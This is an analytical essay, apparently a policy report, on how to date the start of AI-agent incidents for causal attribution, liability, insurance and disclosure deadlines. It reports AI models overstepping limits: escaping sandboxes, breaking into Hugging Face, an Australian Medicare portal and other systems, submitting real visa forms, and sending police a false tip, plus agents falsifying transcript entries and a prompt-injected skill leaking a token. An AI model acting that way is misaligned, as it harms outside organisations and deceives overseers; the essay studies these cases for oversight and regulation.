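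Anthropic trusts these results less than it trusts the models' reasoning text and their answers to follow-up questions. Another Claude model invented the tool results in the longer reruns, and the transcripts contained earlier misbehaviour that may have encouraged more. Most of the edits also changed what the model saw, so they show which information would have stopped it, whereas the formal definition requires a corrected action.

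### When no single step is decisive

Changing one step at a time works poorly when several agents contribute to a loss. Three variations on the hypothetical case show why.

In the first case, one agent copies the token into a shared file and another emails the file to the attacker. A refusal by either would have saved the records, so both errors were decisive and they are joint causes. The rule selects the earlier error only by convention.

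In the second case, one agent sends the token. Another agent with the same skill is a backup cause, meaning it would have sent the token an hour later if the first had not. Correcting the first agent leaves the outcome unchanged, so Δ = 0. The backup agent did nothing, so it made no mistake to correct. The formula therefore yields no decisive error, although the first agent plainly leaked the token.

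In the third case, three agents send the token on the same day. Correcting any one of them would not change the outcome, a situation philosophers call overdetermination, so again no agent made a decisive error.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed an account of actual causation that handles such cases, and *AUDITA* (2026) uses a later version. An event is a cause if changing it, while holding some other facts as they actually were, would have prevented the outcome. The cause must also contain no unnecessary parts.

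This resolves the backup case. The second agent in fact sent nothing, so the investigator holds that fixed, changes the first agent's action and finds that the records are safe. The first agent's action is therefore a cause. In the case with three agents, if the investigator changes one agent's action and holds the other two fixed, those two still send the token, so no agent's action is a cause by itself. Changing all three actions saves the records, so together they are the cause and each is part of it.

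Deciding what caused an outcome is NP-hard in general, so the computation required can grow very rapidly with the number of events. *AUDITA* therefore discards any action whose effect never reached the outcome, then examines the rest of the incident one slice at a time.

The Hugging Face break-in resembles the case of three agents on a much larger scale. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes a measure for such groups. It compares the harm an investigator could remove by taking out the whole group with the harm they could remove by taking out one agent at a time. A value near 1 means that no single agent was decisive and the combination produced the harm. The measure also guards against an attacker who spreads an act over many agents so that none appears responsible.

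### Unresolved verdicts and graded responsibility

An investigator can decline to name a decisive step. Pakhomov and Nijkamp would mark any causal claim not supported by a direct test or a validated method as not "intervention-verified", and the same label would suit a date that rests on such a claim. This is more informative than the forced choice in Who&When, where annotators had to blame an agent even when none had made an obvious mistake. It also hinders the cleanup little, because the company can still date the first compromise and the first damage.

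Another reply is to grade responsibility. *AUDITA* uses a formula by Hana Chockler and Halpern that gives each cause a degree of 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other things that would have to change before this one made a difference. Each of the three agents that sent the token gets 1/3, because the other two would have to change first. The two joint causes get 1 each, because changing either one alone would have prevented the loss. The degrees can add up to more than 1, so they aren't shares of the blame.

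Shah calculates each step's share of the effect by rerunning an agent with different combinations of steps changed. In an artificial example with a known answer, the method correctly gave two interacting steps shares of 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant step a share of about zero. He has validated the method only on artificial examples.

On all of these measures, responsibility involves more than causing a loss. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) describes models of responsibility that require both control and knowledge, such as an ability to foresee the consequences. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that responsibility may depend on what each agent was able to do.

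Attribution scores can help a company divide repair work between its installation checks and its agent's handling of instructions, but they don't establish when the incident began. If the installation on Day 0 scores 0.44 and the leak on Day 12 scores 0.45, the difference is too small to justify moving the start by 12 days. The company would do better to report both dates, the policy under which the installation counts as a mistake, and the number of reruns in which correcting each step prevented the leak.

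## Dating from the first damage: liability, insurance and harm thresholds

Civil law tends to date harm from the first damage, because it mostly compensates people for injury, not for having been at risk. In the hypothetical case, the agent has sent out the token by Day 12, but no customer could expect to win compensation at that point because none has lost anything. That changes on Day 40, when the thief copies their records.

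Courts may date harm from the first damage even when they know exactly when the careless act happened. In *Guaranty National Insurance Co. v. Azrock Industries Inc.* (2000), the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit described a case in which somebody mishandled legal papers while an insurance policy was in force. The resulting judgment came outside the policy period, so the policy didn't apply. In another case, a ship took on fuel contaminated with water, and the court dated the damage from when a chemical test could have revealed it, not from when the crew loaded the fuel.

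A loss is also often easier to date than its cause. Accounts of the Hugging Face break-in start as much as 82 days apart, but the two companies' logs record nearly the same time for the agents' entry. Data theft can be an exception, because the owner still has the original. If the company in the hypothetical case kept no record of who read its database, Day 40 could be as hard to establish as Day 0.

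### An act that is over before the harm

Judith Jarvis Thomson examined the underlying puzzle of when a killing takes place in *The Time of a Killing* (1971). *Shooting, Killing, and Dying* (Bennett, 1973) presents it as a duel in which A shoots B at dawn and B dies of the wound at dusk. Saying that A killed B at dawn suggests that B was dead by noon, while saying that A killed B at dusk suggests that A did something to B that evening, even though A might have died at dawn. Thomson held that no short answer is fully satisfactory.

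Bennett answers that A performed one action, at dawn, and that it became a killing at dusk. An action can acquire a new description after it is over, if the description depends on later events. Wagner's mother gave birth to the composer of *Parsifal* in 1813, but nobody could have truthfully described the birth that way until he composed the opera decades later. Thomson had dismissed this kind of answer as "merely fanciful". Bennett replies that it only sounds strained, and that legal procedure already works this way, since prosecutors can charge A with assault while B is alive and change the charge to homicide when B dies.

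On this view, the agent leaked a token on Day 12, but the harm began on Day 40, when the leak led to a data theft. A court that dates the harm from Day 40 can still ask whether the company was careless on Day 0. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicts that companies using agents will increasingly need reasonable protections as attacks by agents come to look foreseeable. That affects how courts judge a company's earlier conduct, but it doesn't change the date of the loss.

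Bennett allows that a wound can be fatal from the start if death is certain to follow. A leaked token doesn't meet that test because the company can replace it, though a leaked fingerprint, which its owner can't replace, comes closer.

### When a claim begins and when time runs out

A claim *accrues* when the injured person first becomes able to sue. If the claim requires damage, it normally can't accrue before the damage occurs. Accrual usually starts the limitation period, the time within which the person must sue. Starting the period then would be unfair when the injury stays hidden. A worker who inhaled asbestos might fall ill 20 years later and find that the period had ended long before.

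Courts deal with this through the discovery rule, which starts the limitation period when the injured person discovers the injury or reasonably should have. In *Keene Corporation v. Insurance Company of North America* (1981), the D.C. Circuit noted that courts generally date a disease for limitation purposes from when it manifests. An earlier date would bar valid claims, and the aim of protecting defendants from stale claims doesn't justify that.

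In the hypothetical case, a limitation period that runs from damage starts on Day 40. Under the discovery rule, the period starts when the customers learn of the theft or should have. That is Day 60 if the company writes to them that day and they have no other way of finding out. This date differs from the company's own awareness date, which starts the reporting clock.

### Four ways to date a hidden injury

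Insurance raises a harder version of the problem, because a company may change insurers between the cause and the harm. Keene Corporation made insulation containing asbestos from 1948 to 1972 and later faced more than 6,000 lawsuits. Four insurers had covered it at various times between 1961 and 1980, and each either refused to pay or accepted only part of the cost. Their policies covered bodily injury during the policy period, but a worker could inhale the fibres under one insurer, develop the disease under a second and notice symptoms under a third.

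Courts have dated such an injury in four main ways. The table applies each to the hypothetical case and shows which insurer would pay if the company had changed insurers after Day 30 or after Day 45.

| Approach | What triggers the insurance | Resulting day | Change after Day 30 | Change after Day 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | First contact with the harmful substance | Day 0 | Old insurer | Old insurer |
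| Injury in fact | Real injury, even if nobody could detect it yet | Day 40 | New insurer | Old insurer |
| Manifestation | The injury becomes evident or identifiable | Day 47 | New insurer | New insurer |
| Continuous trigger | Any point from exposure to manifestation | Days 0 to 47 | Either | Either |

Two of these dates are open to argument. Courts that use the exposure approach treat inhalation as an injury because the fibres damage lung tissue straight away. An unread skill does no damage, so an insurer could argue that exposure began on Day 12, when the agent read the instructions. Manifestation usually means either symptoms or a diagnosis. The odd traffic on Day 47 is a symptom, but staff didn't have the full diagnosis until Day 52.

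Injury in fact matches first damage most closely. It is hard to apply in asbestos cases because a court has to hold a small trial for each worker to find out when their lungs were overwhelmed. If a company kept a database log, a court could use it to find out in minutes when records were stolen.

#### Why the court in Keene chose the whole period

The D.C. Circuit rejected exposure as the only trigger because it would deny a manufacturer protection it had bought. An insured manufacturer would not be covered for a disease that appeared during the policy but came from exposure in an earlier, uninsured year. Using manifestation alone would leave out diseases caused by exposure during the policy that appeared after coverage ended. By about 1976 insurers could predict thousands of future asbestos cases and stopped selling adequate cover, so this rule would have let them escape most of the cost.

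The court therefore held that exposure, the development of the disease and its manifestation each trigger a policy. Every insurer whose policy is triggered is liable in full, subject to the policy's limits and to terms for sharing the cost with other insurers. Keene chooses one policy to claim under for each injury and can't add the limits of several policies together. Judge Wald agreed about the trigger but thought Keene should pay a share for the years when it had chosen to go without insurance.

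This approach is harder to apply to the token, because asbestos disease develops between exposure and diagnosis, whereas the token did nothing between Day 12 and Day 40. The court in *Keene* said it would reach the same result even if no cell changes were known to occur in the interval. But the Illinois Supreme Court, as the Fifth Circuit recounts, declined to find a trigger in the interval without evidence that the disease was progressing. By that reasoning, a policy that covered only Days 13 to 39 would pay nothing.

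#### How far the analogy goes

These approaches are ways of interpreting insurance contracts, and judges read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour. Which reading helps the policyholder most depends on when they were insured, which is partly why courts have reached irreconcilable results on nearly identical wording. The Fifth Circuit, applying Texas law, dated asbestos disease from exposure. It also accepted a distinction between disease and property damage, which courts applying Texas law had dated from manifestation. An insurer could use that distinction to argue that the damage dates from Day 47.

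The policy in that case defined property damage as physical injury to tangible property, or the loss of its use. Stealing records may cause neither, so a company can't assume that a general liability policy covers the theft.

The D.C. Circuit also refused to borrow a definition of "injury" from another area of law unless the term served a similar purpose there. It considered cases on limitation periods irrelevant to an insurance dispute, although both involved dating the same disease. The law therefore has no single date of first damage that a company could use for every purpose.

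### What AI laws count as reportable harm

Rules on reporting AI incidents use damage mainly to decide whether an event counts as an incident. If the harm is too small or of the wrong kind, the event has no onset date under those rules.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents". *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) lists the harms that qualify: death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property.

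California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers frontier models, which it defines by the computing power used to train them. Their developers must report any "critical safety incident". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, lists four kinds of incident.

| Kind | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, results in death or bodily injury |
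| Catastrophe | A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm |
| Loss of control | Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception | A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the listed types, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

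Deception is the only precursor that California law already treats as an incident before anyone has suffered harm. The law excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

New York and Illinois have laws taking effect on 1 January 2027 with nearly the same definitions as California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) shows that New York's wording on deception matches California's, and the Illinois General Assembly's bill text has the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), one difference is that developers in New York must also report when they reasonably believe an incident has occurred. This lowers the certainty required for a report but not the amount of harm.

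California's reporting form must include "the date of the critical safety incident", but the law doesn't define that date. For incidents that require harm, the natural reading is the date of the harm, since the event doesn't qualify as an incident before then. For deception, the closest match is the date of the model's deceptive act.

The company in the hypothetical case wouldn't have to report under these rules, because the duties fall on the model's developer. Even for the developer, the theft of customer records would probably have no onset date in California, because nobody was hurt and the loss would have to exceed $1 billion. In the EU, Day 40 might qualify as the onset date if the theft of personal data infringed fundamental rights.

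### Whether the 2026 break-outs qualified

OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems during tests in 2026, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini also hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta concluded that no break-out had clearly met the definition the three states share.

California had already reached that view about OpenAI. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that a deputy director of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said at a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". This is hard to dispute for three of the four kinds, because the published accounts describe no deaths or injuries and no losses near $1 billion.

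Deception is a closer question. The exclusion in California's AI law covers only deception, and only when the evaluation was designed to elicit it. ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not whether agents would deceive OpenAI, and METR found that the agents had falsified entries in some transcripts. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exclusion when it reports that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

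A regulator would still have to show that the agents did this to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring, and that their actions demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Agents that can break into one company to improve a test score could presumably do much more damage to a hospital network. But the law doesn't specify how large an increase is "material", so the state's conclusion is reasonable but not the only possible one.

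OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta say it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack at all, since it arguably caused none of the listed harms. Most known break-outs exposed no personal data, which weakens any argument based on fundamental rights.

The European Commission has said in guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. On that reading, the Hugging Face incident qualifies, and 11 July, when agents reached the company's internal data, is a defensible onset date. In the hypothetical case, one could even argue for Day 12, because sending out a token is itself a breach of security. But the guidance isn't binding, and a court could decide that the Commission has added a category of its own, because the Act defines serious incidents by their results and a breach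 may not lead to any of them.

Some of the people closest to California's SB 53 want it to cover more. OpenAI, which once opposed the law, has asked the state to strengthen it, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

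### The period that a damage rule leaves out

The main objection to dating from first damage is that it hides the time when somebody could still have prevented the harm. In the hypothetical case, the company had almost four weeks after the leak to revoke the token. OpenAI staff noticed that agents were on the internet without permission more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Under a rule that counts only damage to outsiders, there might have been nothing to report at that point.

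If no harm follows, an escape may never become public. KQED points out that nobody in Sacramento or Washington knows how often models have escaped at companies that did not disclose it. This is awkward for SB 53, which *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes as a way to learn about AI risks before writing further policy. The paper says California will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. From January 2027, the state must produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. If escapes don't qualify as incidents, the summary could leave out the best evidence from 2026.

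Defenders of a high threshold reply that counting every precursor would overwhelm the people who read the reports. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. A lower threshold would still need a cutoff, since nobody needs a report on each of the thousands of actions in the Hugging Face attack, and agreeing on that cutoff can take years. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that in 2022 the United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, and that it still has no settled definition of a reportable incident.

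Treating precursors as harm could also penalise developers for being open about incidents. Anthropic chose to search old transcripts, found its incidents there and published them. If every escape counted as damage, a developer that searched its logs thoroughly would look worse than one that deleted them.

The worry about candour is weaker when reports are confidential. California exempts critical safety incident reports from its public records law. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, so officials can receive some warnings without anyone calling them harm. But those summaries cover only what a developer has assessed, so they could miss a break-out that nobody foresaw.

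A separate category for near misses would answer much of the objection without changing the date of harm. The leak on Day 12 would be reportable as a hazard, and the customers' claims would still depend on the loss on Day 40. California's treatment of deception shows legislators can make a precursor reportable without classifying it as harm. Extending that to break-outs would require a test that officials can apply on the day of the escape, such as whether a model entered a system its developer had no permission to use.

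## Dating from awareness: what starts a disclosure deadline

A law that defines a reportable incident also has to set a deadline for reporting it. Most legislators count the time from when the organisation learned of the incident, rather than from the first compromise or the first damage, because an organisation can't report an incident it doesn't know about.

In the hypothetical case, a three-day deadline counted from the theft on Day 40 would expire on Day 43, four days before staff notice anything. If counted from the installation of the skill, it would expire on Day 3, before the agent had read the hidden instruction. Either way, the company would have broken the law before it could comply. Many other companies would too, since the median dwell time in Mandiant's 2025 cases was two weeks.

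A deadline that has already passed also discourages reporting. A company that finds a four-month-old break-in would have to admit it was late if it reported, and waiting a few more weeks would hardly make things worse for it. If the deadline runs from discovery, the company can still report on time.

The awareness date starts the duty to disclose, but the harm may have begun earlier. The report can still give the earlier dates. On the US form for listed companies, for example, the company describes the timing of the incident as well as its nature and scope.

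### The rules compared

Several EU and US rules could apply to an agent incident. The GDPR is the EU's data protection law, NIS2 is its cybersecurity directive for important services, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of hardware and software. In the United States, publicly listed companies report important events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on Form 8-K. CIRCIA is the 2022 law on cyber incidents in critical infrastructure. The periods for the three state AI laws come from Fischer and Presta.

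| Rule | What starts the clock | Period | Recipient | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | An organisation becomes aware of a breach of personal data it controls | 72 hours, where feasible | Data protection authority | May 2018 |
| NIS2, Article 23 | An organisation becomes aware of a significant incident | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, then a month for the final report | National cyber response team or regulator | October 2024 |
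| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | A manufacturer becomes aware of a severe incident, or of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report | National cyber response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | September 2026 |
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | A listed company decides that an incident is material | Four business days | The public, through the SEC | December 2023 |
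| CIRCIA | An infrastructure operator reasonably believes that a covered incident has occurred | 72 hours | US cybersecurity agency (CISA) | When CISA's final rule takes effect |
| AI Act, Article 73 | The provider of a high-risk system establishes a causal link to a serious incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one | Immediately, and at most 15 days after awareness (10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure) | National market regulator | August 2026 in the original text |
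| AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involves one of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office | August 2025 |
| General-purpose AI code of practice | A developer becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | EU AI Office | August 2025 (voluntary) |
| California SB 53 | A developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour report an authority such as the police | January 2026 |
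| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | A developer learns of a critical safety incident (in New York, a reasonable belief is enough) | 72 hours | State authorities | January 2027 |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, and Article 73 has no practical effect until those rules apply. The same package would extend the GDPR's deadline for reporting breaches to 96 hours and limit the reporting duty to breaches likely to put people at high risk.

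The rules also differ in whom they bind. The GDPR, NIS2, the SEC's rule and CIRCIA mostly apply to the organisation that suffered the incident. A developer whose agent breaks into someone else's system may not have to report it under any of them, and Fischer and Presta find that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report such break-outs. The rules written for AI developers fill part of the gap, but each defines reportable harm differently.

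### What counts as knowing

"Awareness" sounds like a fact about an organisation, but each rule has to define it, and the definitions lead to different dates.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, treats an organisation as aware under the GDPR once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that an incident has compromised personal data. The organisation may carry out a short investigation first. Odd traffic on Day 47 would probably justify an investigation without starting the disclosure deadline.

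The SEC's disclosure deadline starts running when the company decides that the incident is material, not when it learns of the incident. "Material" roughly means that a reasonable investor would probably consider the incident important. The company must make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident, but the rule sets no number of days for the decision. Two companies that discover the same theft on the same morning could therefore both act lawfully and have deadlines a week apart.

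The reporting deadlines in Article 73 of the AI Act and in the code of practice depend on knowledge of the cause. This matters for agents because an attacker who uses a stolen token appears in the logs as a trusted user. A company might spend three weeks treating the theft as an ordinary stolen password. The GDPR's notification period would run during that time, while the provider of the AI system would have no reason to suspect its system was involved. Article 73 also sets an outer limit of 15 days from awareness of the serious incident. But the Act defines a serious incident as one that an AI system led to, so a provider could argue that it wasn't aware of one until it suspected the system.

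The Hugging Face attack shows the same split. Hugging Face knew of the intrusion by about 13 July, but OpenAI connected its agents to it only on 20 July. Under the code's five-day period for cybersecurity breaches, OpenAI's deadline would have been 25 July. The duty may not have applied, however, because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, points out that Europe's rules may not cover it.

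People in the same organisation also learn things at different times. At OpenAI, on-call staff knew about the agents' message board more than a week before the leaders responsible for incident response did. The US health privacy rules treat an organisation as knowing whatever any member of its workforce knows, apart from the person who committed the breach. Few of the rules in the table are as clear, and a company can have days longer to disclose if only a senior manager's knowledge counts.

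### Four clocks on the constructed example

Suppose the company in the hypothetical case is listed in the United States, has European customers and provides a service that NIS2 covers. Suppose also that Day 47 is a Friday, and that the company tells the model's developer everything it learns on the day it learns it. The table shows when each report would be due, counting from each of the three possible awareness dates.

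| Clock | Starts Day 47, odd traffic (Friday) | Starts Day 50, link to the agent (Monday) | Starts Day 52, loss confirmed (Wednesday) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 early warning, 24 hours | Day 48 | Day 51 | Day 53 |
| GDPR notice, 72 hours | Day 50 | Day 53 | Day 55 |
| Code of practice, 5 days | Day 52 | Day 55 | Day 57 |
| SEC filing, 4 business days | Day 53 | Day 54 | Day 58 |

Moving the awareness date by five days moves most of the deadlines by five days. The SEC's deadline can shift by a different number of days than the awareness date because weekends don't count. If a company becomes aware on Monday instead of the previous Friday, its filing is due one day later, but moving awareness from Monday to Wednesday delays the filing by four days.

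In practice, the rules wouldn't all use the same column. The GDPR clock would most likely start on Day 52, when staff confirm that personal data is gone, so notice would be due on Day 55. NIS2 covers incidents capable of causing serious damage, so a regulator could reasonably say that the clock started on Day 50 and the early warning was due on Day 51. The SEC's clock might start later than any date in the table. If the board decided on Day 54, a Friday, that the theft was material, the filing would be due on Day 60.

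The developer's deadline is the least certain, because it depends on somebody telling the developer that its model was involved. The company has the trace, and if it said nothing, the developer might never become aware and the deadline would never start. The code of practice also binds only developers that signed it.

### How long disclosure took in 2026

In September and October 2026, three developers disclosed incidents that had happened months earlier. None clearly missed a known reporting deadline, but the cases show how much time passed before discovery and how much passed between discovery and disclosure.

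| Organisation affected | Agent's action | Developer knew | Organisation informed | Public informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services Australia (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September |
| New South Wales crime statistics bureau (OpenAI) | June | Mid-August | 18 September | 28 September |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (OpenAI) | June | Mid-August | 24 September | 28 September |
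| Three companies (Google) | May | Late July | Date not public | 18 September |
| US State Department (Anthropic) | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |
| Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | July | Late September | Early October | 9 October |

#### OpenAI and the Medicare statistics portal

OpenAI asked an internal model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures and broke into a statistics service run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it has found no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed.

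Documents released in the Australian parliament date most of what followed. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the model gained access between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of old training and evaluation runs. At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, it emailed Services Australia's address for tip-offs from the public. Staff there first noticed the email in a daily check almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email.

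The email came 83 days after the break-in. OpenAI took 54 days to discover what its model had done and another 29 to tell the agency. Press accounts of the delay differ because they count from different dates. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts it at nearly three months, counting from the break-in, while Fischer and Presta put it at a month, counting from OpenAI's discovery. An awareness rule would count only the time since the discovery.

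The 29 days mattered because Services Australia couldn't begin to fix the weakness until it read the email, 30 days after OpenAI had documented the incident. Anyone else who knew about the weakness could have used it throughout that time.

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, reports that OpenAI informed the Victorian health department on the same day as Services Australia, and the other two agencies later. It informed the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare last, on 24 September. That case was the least serious, since attempts to bypass access controls had failed and the downloaded material appears to have been public.

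In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, OpenAI apologised for the break-ins and for the response. The company admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

Waiting didn't make the first notice accurate, either. The email of 10 September said OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. By the end of the month, OpenAI's statement listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. An agency that relied on the email might have left passwords unchanged for more than two weeks.

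#### Google's Gemini and three companies

In May, Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three companies during a security test run by Irregular, which also supplied the environments in Anthropic's incidents. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes Irregular as saying it notified the AI companies concerned in late July. Google's awareness date therefore depended on when a contractor reported the breach. Many security laws cover this situation. Under the GDPR, for instance, a contractor that processes personal data must tell its client about a breach without undue delay, and the client's 72 hours normally start when it learns of the breach.

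Google made sure the three companies knew, but it didn't tell the public until *The Wall Street Journal* asked, nearly two months after Irregular's notice. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google thought the incidents didn't require public disclosure. That position is easier to defend than OpenAI's delay in Australia. The affected companies needed to know quickly to secure their systems, whereas publication could do little for them and might have drawn attention to their weaknesses. But if Google had told nobody else, researchers and officials might never have learned that a fourth developer, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had the same problem.

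#### Anthropic's visa forms

One of Anthropic's models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the model did this once in May and 19 times in August. The department processed none of the applications.

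Anthropic discovered the submissions in late September, informed the department on 8 October and published a report the next day. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact as minimal and does not name the organisations, partly at their request. The company took at least four months to discover the first submission, made in May, and about two more weeks to report it. If someone had discovered it within a few weeks, Anthropic could have fixed the practice form before August and avoided the other 19 submissions.

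In July, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, observes that the case involves at least three clocks. The police complained that the tip took roughly two months to detect and report, and most of that time passed before it was detected. A deadline that starts at awareness would have counted only the time from late September to early October.

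In every case with usable dates, the developer took longer to learn of the incident than it then took to notify the organisation. A strict deadline would have shortened only the delay in notification. That could still have saved nearly a month in the Medicare portal case, but at most two weeks in the visa forms case.

### How the EU and the White House responded

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for those models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the office had requested information about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are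 used.

The EU AI Office requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic about their summer incidents after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. A request for information is an early step, and the office has not announced that either company reported late. It would first have to establish that the duty to report applied. Lawyers dispute the reach of the EU AI Act, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

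The office can also know about an incident without receiving a report. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems", although the office knew about it and was in contact with the company. A formal report is still useful in such a case because it records the company's dates, and "without undue delay" is hard to enforce without a written record of when the company knew.

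In response to Anthropic's disclosure, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI that President Trump announced in October, said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that the process was "not optional". Curi and colleagues point out that the statement didn't explain how the government would enforce this or what the penalties would be. The statement also didn't define an incident or specify which event starts the deadline. If the deadline runs from discovery, Anthropic took up to two and a half weeks to disclose. If it runs from the agent's action, no developer in the cases above could have complied, because none of them knew about the action when it happened.

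Within days, NIST and two other US agencies published more precise voluntary guidance, which Hoefer describes. The guidance defines a *control incident* as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the developer. The visa submissions appear to qualify. The leak on Day 12 in the hypothetical case probably doesn't, because the guidance excludes actions that result mainly from an attacker's instructions. A company would treat that leak as an ordinary cybersecurity incident and follow the deadlines for those.

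This definition could allow earlier reports. Under it, OpenAI would plausibly have had a control incident to report on 27 June, two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, even though no outsider had yet lost anything in that chain of events. But the guidance is voluntary, and a report would have helped only if somebody had acted on it.

### How an organisation can postpone awareness

The main weakness of an awareness rule is that an organisation influences when it becomes aware, and can postpone the date most simply by not looking. OpenAI found the Australian break-ins because it chose to review old runs, and Anthropic's searches turned up several incidents. KSL's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* covers the January incident that Anthropic's first search missed. A developer that never opened its old transcripts would have had no deadline to meet, so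 the rule places its burden on the companies that searched.

This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Reading transcripts costs money, and OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. A manager deciding whether to pay for such a review knows that each discovery may start a legal deadline that would not start if the transcripts went unread.

A company can also delay the deadline by continuing to investigate. A security team usually wants to know which systems an intruder reached before it tells anyone, and an early mistake can be embarrassing. But an investigation can always continue, so if the clock starts only when the company is sure, the company chooses its own deadline. OpenAI concedes in its apology that waiting to investigate further was its mistake in Australia. The company had documented the central facts by 12 August.

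#### Treating an organisation as knowing what it should have known

The US health privacy rules treat an organisation as having discovered a breach of medical data on the first day that it knew of the breach, or would have known "by exercising reasonable diligence". Lawyers call the second kind of knowledge *constructive knowledge*. Under this rule, an organisation that ignored its own alerts could miss a deadline without having understood what the alerts meant.

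The rule needs a standard for diligence, and agents make that standard hard to set. In the hypothetical case, the trace recorded the leaked token on Day 12. If the law treated everything in a trace as known, a three-day clock would expire on Day 15, long before any person had read the entry, which is the problem awareness rules are meant to solve. If a reasonable company would review its agents' traces weekly, the law might treat the company in this case as knowing about the leak by Day 19. That date seems fair and would leave three weeks to revoke the token.

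A constructive-knowledge rule also invites hindsight. OpenAI's alert of 27 June looked like an obvious warning after the Hugging Face attack, but at the time staff saw an evaluation behaving strangely inside OpenAI's own network. They could not have known about a break-in that happened on 11 July. At most, the rule could move the date of OpenAI's awareness of the attack from 20 July back to some day after 11 July, when a reasonable review of its agents' traces would have revealed it.

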